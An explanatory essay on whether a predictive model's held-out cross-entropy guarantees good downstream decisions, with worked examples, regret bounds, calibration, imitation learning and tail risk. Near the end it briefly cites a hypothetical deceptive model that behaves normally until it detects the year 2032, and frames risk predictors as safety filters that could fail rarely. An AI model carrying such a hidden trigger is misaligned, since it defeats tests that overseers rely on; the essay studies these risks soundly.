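# Does Held-Out Cross-Entropy Predict How Good a Learned Model's Decisions Will Be?

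## What cross-entropy measures and what a decision needs

Many AI systems contain one part that predicts and another that acts on the prediction. The predictor may estimate the next word of a text, the next state of a robot's surroundings, what a human demonstrator would do, or the chance that a patient will fall ill. Developers usually train it to minimize cross-entropy and judge it by its average cross-entropy on held-out data, which falls as the forecasts improve. They want the whole system to make good decisions. A low cross-entropy guarantees this under some conditions, but under others the decisions can still be very bad.

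This matters for AI safety because several proposals for controlling capable systems depend on an accurate predictor, such as one that estimates the chance of harm so that the system can block any action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. If such a predictor can score well and still be badly wrong in the few cases where a serious outcome depends on its forecast, developers who rely on the score will have no warning.

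### The score and its two parts

A predictive model takes some context and returns a probability for each possible outcome. For a language model, the outcomes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a medical risk model, there may be just two, such as a stroke within ten years or no stroke. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how developers test a language model. They fit it to a training set, compare versions on a development set, and score the final version on held-out data, a test set that they have kept out of training altogether. If some test sentences slip into the training set, the model gives them inflated probabilities and the score comes out too good. The test set should also resemble the intended use, so a system for transcribing chemistry lectures should be tested on chemistry lectures.

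The score for each held-out case is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Cross-entropy, or log loss, is the average of these scores over all cases, measured in nats. A case scores 0 nats if the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 1, 0.69 nats if it gave 0.5, 4.6 nats if it gave 0.01, and infinity if it gave 0.

Let $p$ stand for the true probabilities and $q$ for the model's. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the expected score as a sum:

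$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y \mid x)\right] = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q_x)}_{\text{excess loss}}$$

The entropy is the expected loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For a fair coin, for instance, no forecaster can expect a loss below 0.69 nats per toss. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over outcomes drawn from $p$, and it is the extra loss due to the model's errors. It is zero only when $q$ equals $p$.

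Papers on language models often report perplexity instead, which is $e$ raised to the power of the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 109 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 109 equally likely words. Jurafsky and Martin give that figure for a model that predicts each word from the two before it, trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. A model that uses only one preceding word gets 170, and one that ignores context gets 962. The corresponding cross-entropies are 4.69, 5.14 and 6.87 nats per word. Such comparisons are valid only between models with the same vocabulary, so some researchers measure the loss per byte of text.

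### Why the excess stays out of sight

An experimenter who simulates the data knows $p$ and can compute both terms. With real data we have only samples from $p$, as Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) stress in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, and a held-out test gives only the sum of the two terms. A loss of 3 nats on a word could come from a good model on an open-ended sentence or a poor model on an easy one. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) states that nobody can know how much of the loss on a word is excess without asking humans.

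Subtracting the entropy floor from the loss would require a separate estimate of it. People have tried to estimate the entropy of English text since Claude Shannon's guessing games around 1950, but the estimates converge extremely slowly, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026). A model's own loss gives only an upper bound. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured that bound with four models, giving them increasing amounts of preceding text. Shannon had thought that the entropy per character levelled off at about 100 characters of context, but on web text the models' loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters. On poetry it did seem to flatten.

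*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines the floor as the loss of the best possible predictor given the available inputs. The floor therefore depends on what those inputs are. Adding parameters or training data doesn't change it, but adding context can lower part of it.

The most current estimate of the loss floor for large models is probably from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who fitted curves of loss against model size on web text from August 2026 and extended them to infinite size. Their central estimate is 0.317 nats per byte, but the fits are consistent with anything from 0.260 to 0.334, which is the score of the best open model they tested. This leaves a wide range for that model's excess loss, on which guarantees about decisions depend. The excess is about 0.016 nats per byte on the central estimate, but could be anywhere from 0 to 0.074.

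Checking calibration does not solve this problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, the events to which it assigns a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model that ignores all context and always assigns each word its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated but has a very large excess loss.

Developers report loss per token or per byte because the probability of any text shrinks as the text grows, but a system often acts on a whole answer or plan. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before, so the log probabilities add. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) uses the resulting identity that the excess loss of a sequence of $T$ tokens is $T$ times the average excess loss per token.

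Suppose a model matches the true distribution except that, at every step, it puts 1% of its probability on tokens that never occur there in real text. Its excess cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.99$, only about 0.01 nats per token, or 5 nats over 500 tokens. If the model generates 500 tokens itself, its chance of avoiding every wrong token is $0.99^{500}$, which is under 1%.

### From a forecast to an action

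Judging a decision requires a utility, a number for how good each outcome is for whoever is deciding. The best action has the highest expected utility, which is the average utility over outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. Regret is the expected utility of the best action minus that of the chosen action. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The simplest policy built on a forecast is to act whenever the predicted risk passes a threshold.

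Medical statisticians use the same device. In *Decision curve analysis*, the threshold is the lowest predicted risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to intervene. It depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary intervention. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the procedure is worth doing when the predicted risk is above 1/(4+1), or 0.2.

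Suppose a precaution lowers utility by 0.10 units and fully prevents a harm that would lower it by 1 unit. Taking the precaution always loses 0.10 units, and the average loss from skipping it equals the risk times 1 unit, so one should take it whenever the risk is above 0.10. If the true risk is 0.12 in every case, skipping the precaution loses 0.12 units on average, so taking it is better by 0.02 units.

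Model A puts the risk at 0.30. This is far too high, but it is above the threshold, and a system that follows A acts rightly. Model B puts it at 0.09. That is a close estimate, and a system that follows B wrongly does nothing, at a regret of 0.02 per case. The entropy of an event with probability 0.12 is 0.367 nats, which in this invented case anyone can subtract:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
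| Predicted risk (true risk 0.12) | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Cross-entropy, nats | 0.458 | 0.372 |
| Excess loss, nats | 0.091 | 0.005 |
| Regret if the precaution costs 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Regret if the precaution costs 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |

A's excess loss is about eighteen times B's, yet A gives the better decision. B would still have the lower loss with unlimited held-out data, and the mismatch doesn't come from sampling error or a trick in the data.

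The last row shows why the score favours B all the same. If the precaution costs 0.20, the right choice at a risk of 0.12 is to leave things alone, and now A goes wrong, by a larger amount. A's forecast leads to a mistake for any threshold between 0.12 and 0.30, B's only for thresholds between 0.09 and 0.12. Log loss adds up mistakes over all the thresholds that somebody might have. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give the formula, which goes back to work in the 1960s. For the excess loss it reads

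$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \int_0^1 \frac{\text{regret}(c)}{c(1-c)}\,dc$$

where $c$ is the cost of the precaution relative to the harm. (Flores and colleagues count regret from perfect foresight, so that even the right action in the example, at $c = 0.10$, has a regret of 0.088 and the wrong one 0.108. The difference is the same 0.02.) The weight $1/(c(1-c))$ is about 4 for a threshold of one half and about 100 for a threshold of 0.01, so the score leans heavily towards decisions with lopsided stakes.

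This makes log loss a sensible summary for someone who does not yet know which threshold will apply. But if the threshold is exactly 0.10, log loss mixes the one relevant decision with many that will never come up. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging only over the thresholds that are plausible for the intended use, which seems right when someone can name them. That is harder for a general-purpose language model, because its developers can't list the decisions that will depend on its output.

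A threshold decision needs less information than a forecast that minimizes log loss. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, notes that a classifier with a cut-off at one half may make the same decision at probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, while minimizing log loss requires different forecasts for the two cases. Better forecasts can therefore lower the loss a good deal without changing any decision.

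In the example, the system's choice has no effect on the next case, but many systems run in a closed loop, where their actions affect their later inputs. A robot that turns left sees what lies on the left, and a language model uses each sentence it writes as context for the next. When developers compute a language model's held-out loss, however, they supply the real preceding text at every step, whatever the model would have written. Cotterell and colleagues describe a problem with training models in the same way, known as exposure bias. Because the model is never trained on its own output, small errors can compound once it writes on its own. The held-out average therefore covers contexts drawn from the data, while the system acts in contexts it has partly created. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to score a model and the cases it is used on.

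### Ranking, average regret and the worst case

"Does low cross-entropy mean good decisions?" runs together three questions that have different answers.

One question is about ranking, that is, whether the model with the lower loss makes better decisions. Models A and B show that it doesn't always. Experiments are needed to find out how often the order flips in practice, and opinions differ in emphasis. Jurafsky and Martin say that lower perplexity usually goes with better results on a task but does not guarantee them, and they advise confirming any gain on the task itself. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical study of how a language model's initial training on text prepares it for later tuning, calls cross-entropy a potentially poor predictor of later performance and proposes another quantity instead. The unknown floor doesn't affect a ranking by loss. The entropy is the same for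 both models on the same test data, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their excesses.

The floor does matter for average regret, which is how much a system can lose per case when its predictor has a given excess loss above the floor. Average regret has an upper bound that depends on the square root of the excess, provided the cases in use resemble the cases scored. Applying the bound requires knowing the excess or an upper limit on it, and for natural text the excess can't be determined from the test.

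A model with a small average excess can still be badly wrong in its worst case. A model that is perfect on 999 cases in a thousand and has an excess of 5 nats on the last one has the same average excess as model B, 0.005 nats. An excess of 5 nats is about what a model gets for giving a probability of 0.7% to something that is certain to happen. Whether such a model is safe to act on depends on what is at stake in that one case and how often the system's own choices lead to it.

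## Theory: when a low average loss guarantees good decisions

A small excess loss limits average regret for every decision at once, provided that the mix of cases is the same in use as in testing and that the stakes are finite.

### A single decision

Call $U$ the gap between the best and the worst utility that any action can lead to. The system takes the action that looks best under its forecast $q$ rather than under the true probabilities $p$. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any one event. Replacing $p$ by $q$ changes the expected utility of a given action by at most $U$ times that distance. At worst, then, the forecast overrates the chosen action by this amount and underrates the best action by the same amount. The chosen action looked at least as good as the best one, so its true expected utility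 falls short by no more than the two errors added together:

$$\text{regret} \le 2U \cdot \mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

Pinsker's inequality, which Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, call the most celebrated inequality of its kind, puts total variation at no more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Substituting it gives

$$\text{regret} \le U\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

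This holds in each context separately, but a test yields only an average over contexts. By Jensen's inequality, the average of several square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so the bound carries over:

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\text{regret}] \le U\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_x\,\|\,q_x)}$$

A mean excess of 0.01 nats therefore allows an average regret of up to $0.14U$, and 0.0001 nats allows up to $0.014U$. Reducing this upper bound by a factor of ten requires reducing the excess by a factor of a hundred.

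No bound based on the excess alone can be much tighter. Suppose a system bets on one of two outcomes and gets $U$ if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first outcome has a true probability of 0.57, but the model gives it just under 0.50. The excess is 0.0098 nats, the system bets on the wrong outcome, and its regret is $0.57U - 0.43U = 0.14U$, the most the bound allows. Most forecasts lead to less regret than their bound allows. Model B in the earlier example had an excess of 0.005 nats, which gives a bound of 0.10 units, but its regret was only 0.02.

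The square root arises because the decision switches abruptly at a threshold. Near even odds, an error of size $d$ in a probability adds about $2d^2$ nats to the expected log loss, but it can produce a regret proportional to $d$ if the threshold falls between the forecast and the true probability. The guarantee is stronger when the loss varies smoothly with the forecast. A loss is called proper if a forecaster minimizes it, on average, by reporting the true probability. Painsky and Wornell prove that for yes/no outcomes, the regret under any smooth, convex, proper loss is at most a constant times the KL divergence. For instance, the excess squared error never exceeds the excess log loss. A developer who doesn't know which of these losses others will use to judge the forecasts can therefore minimize log loss, which lowers an upper bound on the regret under each of them. The drawback is slower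 convergence, because the excess log loss can be the last of these measures to approach zero.

### Every threshold at once

For yes/no outcomes, the formula given earlier, which adds up regret over all thresholds to get the KL divergence, is simple to prove. If the threshold $c$ lies between the forecast $q$ and the true risk $p$, the regret is $|p-c|$, as *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) derives, and otherwise it is zero. For a forecast that is too low, the weighted sum is

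$$\int_q^p \frac{p-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc = \int_q^p \left(\frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{1-c}\right)dc = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The right-hand side is the KL divergence. The same steps work for a forecast that is too high.

The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that every proper score is a weighted sum of threshold costs. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that this result assumes each decision-maker sets the threshold correctly for their own costs. Proper scores differ in how they weight the thresholds. Weighting all thresholds evenly, for instance, gives half the squared error. The choice of score matters in practice because different proper scores often rank the same forecasts differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds no obvious reason to prefer any one of them in general.

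Flores and colleagues would leave out implausible thresholds, but another option is to give them less weight. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) takes this second approach for AI agents that forecast their own chance of finishing a task, using weights proportional to $c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 4$, the weight peaks at a threshold of 0.25 and the score stays bounded. The lower thresholds put more emphasis on cases where an agent expects success and then fails, a mistake that can delay handing the task to a human.

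Very different forecasts can lead to the same decision at a given threshold. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, compare formulas for combining two assessments of the same question. Given 0.3 and 0.8, averaging yields 0.55, multiplying the odds yields 0.63, and the formula for the chance that at least one of two independent events occurs yields 0.86. Someone who acts above 0.5 would act on all three forecasts, but a threshold of 0.6 would rule out the first, and a threshold of 0.7 would rule out the first two.

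Sevetlidis uses this to show what a model must retain from its input. If a model compresses each input to a summary that is sufficient for the lowest possible log loss, the summary preserves the full probabilities, so it is also sufficient for any decision whose payoff depends only on the outcome and the action. The converse fails because a summary that keeps only what a coarser objective needs can discard information about the outcome. The extra log loss equals this discarded information, $I(Y;X \mid h(X))$, where $h(X)$ is the summary.

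In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, suppose each is the true probability for half of all inputs, and the summary keeps only the fact that both are above one half. The best forecast from this summary is 0.75 for every input, with an excess loss of 0.19 nats. A user with a threshold of 0.5 has no regret, but a user with a threshold of 0.9 makes the wrong decision on every input in the 0.99 group, for an average regret of 0.045 over all inputs. No later training on the same summaries can reduce this regret. The theorem applies to summaries that keep only the minimum information, and a network trained for accuracy may well retain more, but the asymmetry is a good reason to train on log loss when the later decisions are unknown.

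### Guarantees that outcomes can check

The Pinsker bound and the threshold integral both use the excess loss, which developers cannot measure by testing on natural data. Researchers have developed weaker guarantees that developers can check against recorded outcomes.

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that supplies one model of skin diseases to many clinics, each with its own treatments and loss function. The model is decision calibrated for a set of decision problems if, for every problem and every decision rule in the set, the average loss computed from the forecasts equals the actual average loss. A clinic whose problem is in the set can then work out its expected loss before any outcomes come in. It also can't do better, on average, by treating patients as if its loss function were that of another problem in the set.

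The older and stricter requirement is that among all patients who receive a given list of probabilities, the diseases occur with exactly those frequencies. Zhao and colleagues show that this is the same as decision calibration for all possible decisions, and that certifying it can require data exponential in the number of diseases. If each clinic chooses among a limited number of actions, the data required grows only polynomially. Their method adjusts a trained model to be decision-calibrated in this limited case, and it improved decisions on skin-lesion images and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even for decisions between two actions.

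Decision calibration is a weaker guarantee than the Pinsker bound in one respect. It compares a clinic's choices with other uses of the same forecasts, whereas regret compares them with the best choice given all the information available to the model. A model that forecasts the overall disease frequencies for every patient would be decision calibrated, even though the clinic would then treat every patient the same way. The guarantee also holds only on average over the population, not for each individual patient.

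In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) ask what a forecaster must do to protect users whose utilities are unknown. They compare the forecaster with a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of the event. In their main example, an event happens on half of all days, and a forecaster who always states 0 or 1 is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's average squared error is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting one half. A user bets each day on whether the event will happen, winning or losing 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. The user earns an average of 0.3 a day by following the forecaster and 0.4 by following the constant forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any bounded proper score, some forecaster can match the constant forecast on that score and still leave some user clearly worse off.

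The same problem arises with log loss, even though log loss is unbounded and would be infinite for those forecasts of 0 and 1. If the forecaster says 0.08 and 0.92 instead, the log loss is 0.57 nats, compared with 0.69 for the constant forecast. The user, who should bet on the event whenever its probability is above 0.1, makes the same bets as before and still earns 0.3.

Good calibration does protect every user. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if a user's utilities lie between −1 and 1, their regret (how much they lose relative to the constant forecast) is at most four times the total calibration error. Low calibration error is sufficient for low regret but not necessary, so they define the U-calibration error directly as the largest regret of any such user. An analyst can compute it efficiently from forecasts and outcomes. For yes/no events, checking only simple threshold decisions gives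 the answer to within a factor of two.

A later refinement, *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (Luo, Senapati and Sharan, 2025), returns to log loss. It groups the days by the forecast given and uses KL divergence to measure how far each forecast was from the actual frequency on those days. Summed over all days, this divergence equals the log loss the forecaster could have saved by replacing each forecast with that frequency. Over $T$ days, the paper's method keeps this total to roughly $T^{1/3}$. The same rate holds for all bounded proper losses that are smooth enough. For arbitrary bounded proper losses, including those for threshold decisions, the rate worsens to about $T^{2/3}$. This is the square root of $T \times T^{1/3}$, the same penalty for sudden switches as in the Pinsker bound.

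### Sequences and compounding errors

The simplest closed-loop system to analyse is an imitator, which learns a demonstrator's policy from recorded examples and then acts by drawing from what it has learned. Let $P$ be the distribution of whole runs under the demonstrator and $Q$ the distribution under the imitator. The chain rule for KL divergence, which Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, uses for predicted sequences, splits the divergence between them into steps:

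$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\right]$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the two policies' probabilities for the action at step $t$, given the run so far. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy takes it, so the environment's randomness cancels out. The average on the right is over the demonstrator's histories, which are what held-out demonstrations contain. The divergence between whole runs is therefore $T$ times the mean excess per step, even though the imitator will produce its own histories when it acts.

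With 1,000 steps and an excess of 0.0001 nats per step, the total excess is 0.1 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22. The imitator's expected total reward over a run therefore falls short of the demonstrator's by at most about 22% of the range of possible totals. The factor of two in the bound for a single decision doesn't apply here because the imitator doesn't search for the action with the best forecast.

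| Mean excess per step, nats | Largest average regret, one decision | Largest shortfall in return, 1,000-step imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14% of range | no guarantee |
| 0.001 | 4.5% | 71% |
| 0.0001 | 1.4% | 22% |
| 0.00001 | 0.45% | 7% |

The older theory of imitation counted mistakes instead. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell considered a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and an imitator who picks a different action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. If each of $H$ steps can earn a reward of up to 1, the imitator's total reward can fall short of the demonstrator's by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon H^2$, an effect known as the compounding of errors. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition: the imitator makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$,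 and if it never gets back on track, it loses all reward from then on. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the expected shortfall is 48 points out of 1,000 on a run of 1,000 steps, and 187 out of 2,000 on a run twice as long.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that training on log loss can avoid the quadratic growth. They look at the probability that demonstrator and imitator disagree at any point in a run. Until the first disagreement the two have identical histories, so it makes no difference whether one computes this probability on the demonstrator's runs or on the imitator's. A disagreement can cost at most $R$, the range of the total return. For a demonstrator who never randomizes, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

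$$\text{shortfall} \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner can choose from. The length of the run does not appear. With 1,000 demonstrations, a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most 14% of the range. The older analysis multiplies by the length, and for runs of 1,000 steps it gives about seventeen times the range, constants aside, which is no guarantee at all.

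Even so, the shortfall can grow faster than the length of the run when the loss per step is fixed. The imitator that errs with probability 0.0001 per step has an excess log loss of $-\ln 0.9999$, or about 0.0001 nats, per step, and its shortfall nearly quadruples when the run doubles in length. Foster and colleagues prove that the learner's chance of making an error over a whole run depends on the number of demonstrations, so longer demonstrations bring a lower error per step. In their tests on a simulated walking robot, regret did not depend on the length of the task.

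Their theorem requires that the candidates include the demonstrator's true policy and that the learner use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If it learns a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns. If the demonstrator randomizes, the guaranteed shortfall in general shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and when rewards arrive at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. No algorithm avoids this in the worst case, even if it can question the demonstrator during its own runs.

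For language models, a related guarantee concerns Best-of-N, in which a system draws $N$ answers and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. Best-of-N works well if the model rarely assigns far too little probability to a good answer. The coverage profile measures this as the chance that a response drawn from the data is at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the data distribution. According to *The Coverage Principle*, that chance is at most the KL divergence over the whole response divided by $(\ln N - 1)$. For the model in the earlier example, whose excess loss totals 5 nats over 500 tokens, this bound falls below 5% only when $N$ reaches about $10^{44}$.

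The bound is so weak because the divergence adds up over the tokens. *The Coverage Principle* proves that it can grow in proportion to the length of the response, even for very simple model classes that contain the true distribution. Foster and colleagues avoid this problem by using the Hellinger distance, which stays bounded even when a few rare sequences have extreme probability ratios. A low sequence-level KL is therefore sufficient for good imitation, but imitation can also be good when the KL is high.

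### A limit on the total error

The guarantees so far apply to a model that has finished learning, but there is also a limit on the total error of a Bayesian forecaster that keeps learning. The forecaster starts with a set of candidate distributions, gives each a prior weight, and predicts with their weighted average. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the candidates that gave that observation a higher probability.

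Suppose the true distribution $\mu$ is among the candidates and has weight $w$. The average, which Hutter calls $\xi$, includes $w$ times $\mu$, so it gives any sequence at least $w$ times its true probability. The log of the ratio $\mu/\xi$ is then never above $\ln(1/w)$. Taking the average over sequences and applying the chain rule,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\mu_t\,\|\,\xi_t)\right] \le \ln\frac{1}{w} \quad\text{for every } n$$

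If the truth has a prior weight of one in a million, the total expected excess is at most 13.8 nats, however many predictions the forecaster makes. After 100,000 predictions, the mean excess is below 0.00014 nats, and the Pinsker bound on average regret is $0.017U$.

A limit on the total excess also restricts large individual errors, which an average over a test set does not do. The expected number of predictions with an excess above 0.1 nats is at most 138, however many predictions are made. But the bound doesn't determine when they happen, and even one could come at a bad moment. Hutter applies the theory to repeated bets and shows that if any betting scheme is profitable in the long run, the Bayesian forecaster's bets eventually become profitable too, after a time proportional to the divergence between truth and forecast.

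How useful the limit is depends on the prior. In the version that goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, the candidates include every computable distribution, and each candidate's weight halves with every additional bit in the shortest program that describes it. If the true distribution takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is 693 nats in total. The true distribution is very likely to be among so many candidates, but no computer can calculate their weighted average exactly.

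### What the guarantees require

These bounds average over the test cases, so the cases in use must come from the same distribution, or one close to it. If no kind of case is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the test, the mean excess grows by at most a factor of $k$ and the bound on regret by at most $\sqrt{k}$. With $k = 100$, a measured excess of 0.0001 nats guarantees only that regret is at most $0.14U$. For an imitator, the test demonstrations must come from the same demonstrator in the same environment, and the chain rule then accounts for any drift caused by the imitator's own actions. A planner that uses the model to search for actions the demonstrator would never take has no such guarantee.

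The guarantee requires utility to be bounded, and it is useful only if the bound $U$ is small enough. If the worst outcome is a thousand times as bad as the stakes in an ordinary decision, then $U$ is a thousand times those stakes, and an excess loss of 0.0001 nats allows an average regret of fourteen times the ordinary stakes.

Applying the Pinsker bound also requires the true KL divergence or an upper limit on it. For the best open language model that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, their central estimate of the divergence gives a bound of $0.18U$ for a decision that depends on the next byte of text, and the top of their range gives $0.38U$. The full cross-entropy is always a valid upper limit, because entropy can't be negative, but for most text it is far too high to be useful. The divergence is easier to find in two cases. If the demonstrator never randomizes, the entropy of its actions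 is zero, so the test loss equals the divergence. *The Coverage Principle* notes that when a model learns from another model, the teacher's exact probabilities are available, so the developer can calculate the divergence.

The Bayesian bound requires a prior that gives the true distribution some weight, but no test set. Hutter shows that it is enough for the prior to include a close approximation whose total divergence from the true distribution stays within a fixed amount, which is then added to the bound. A constant mismatch at every step eventually exceeds any fixed amount. At 0.001 nats per step, it adds 100 nats over 100,000 predictions to the 14 nats from the prior.

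## Theory: how a low average loss can hide large failures

A low mean excess loss limits how common large errors can be, but it does not rule them out. The KL divergence in a single context is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies: at most one context in 10,000 can have a divergence at least 10,000 times the mean. With a mean of 0.001 nats, a model can therefore diverge by 10 nats on one context in 10,000 if it is perfect on all the others. Over a billion queries, that allows up to 100,000 failures. Popular systems receive that many queries, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) points out that at billions of queries a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur.

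Smaller errors can also reverse a decision, and more of them fit within the same average. Suppose the mean is again 0.001 nats and the errors concern outcomes that are certain to happen:

| Probability the model gives to a certain outcome | Excess, nats | Largest possible share of contexts | Failures in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 in 690 | 1.4 million |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 in 4,600 | 217,000 |
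| 0.000045 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |

Someone who takes a precaution whenever the risk exceeds 0.01 would skip it if the forecast were just below the one in the second row, even though the harm is certain. A low average log loss limits how often this can happen, because each miss of a certain harm adds a lot to the loss. But a rare miss can still be disastrous. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an assistant that is generally safe but once suggests an action that causes large-scale harm. Rare errors also matter more if the system's own output or choices make them common.

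### Probability on things that never happen

Log loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. Probability assigned to impossible outcomes raises the loss only by leaving less for the real ones. This is why the model described earlier, which puts 1% of its probability on tokens that never occur in real text, has a low excess loss but almost always generates at least one of them in 500 tokens.

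The KL divergence is not symmetric. Log loss measures $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which averages over real text. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages over the model's own output and is infinite for this model because the model generates tokens whose true probability is zero. Nobody can compute the reverse divergence for natural text, because that requires knowing the true probability of the model's output.

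For a 95% chance of 500 clean tokens, the probability of junk would have to fall to about 0.01% per token, which corresponds to an excess loss of 0.0001 nats per token. No developer could confirm so small an excess from the loss. For the best open model in the estimate by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the excess could be anywhere up to 0.074 nats per byte, or about 0.3 nats per token at roughly four bytes per token. That range is thousands of times wider than the excess to be confirmed.

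We should expect trained models to contain such junk, because a model that gives zero probability to a word that then appears has an infinite loss. Unless it has learned exactly which words are impossible in each context, it minimizes its expected loss by leaving a little probability on all of them. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) therefore describes a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. The paper shows the consequences with a model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once the model draws a word from the uniform part, it has to predict the next word from a sequence that was not in its training data. That prediction is also poor, and the text turns into nonsense. Neural networks generalize better from unfamiliar sequences, so one bad word need not ruin the rest of the text, but they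 do misplace probability in this way. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that two kinds of network underestimated the probability of well-formed sequences, especially rare ones, and overestimated the probability of rare ill-formed ones.

The usual remedy is truncation, which sets the probability of unlikely words to zero before the model draws the next word. Hewitt and colleagues' method drops a word only if its probability is both below a fixed threshold and low relative to the spread of the whole distribution. Human readers found its long documents more plausible than those from earlier truncation methods. But truncation also removes some rare words that real authors use, and if one of these appears in the test set, the cross-entropy is infinite, even if truncation has improved the model's output.

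### Rare contexts that become common

Suppose that the contexts with a 10-nat error make up one in 10,000 cases in the test but one in ten in use. The mean excess rises from 0.001 nats to 1 nat, although the model has not changed. The multiplier is the factor $k$ from the earlier bound, here called the importance ratio $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[\mathrm{KL}] \le c\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\mathrm{KL}], \qquad c = \max_x \frac{\text{frequency of } x \text{ in use}}{\text{frequency of } x \text{ in the test}}$$

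If a kind of case never occurs in the test, the ratio is infinite and the test score guarantees nothing. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

For a planner, the ratio depends on the plan. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider a controller that learns how a system responds to each action and then computes the cheapest policy according to what it has learned. If it solves this planning problem exactly, its extra cost relative to any other policy $\pi'$ satisfies

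$$\text{extra cost} \le \frac{c_{\hat\pi} + c_{\pi'}}{2}\, H\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad H = \frac{\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $c_{\hat\pi}$ and $c_{\pi'}$ are the importance ratios of the computed policy $\hat\pi$ and of $\pi'$ relative to the training data, KL is the mean excess on that data, and $C$ is the range of possible one-step costs. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before.

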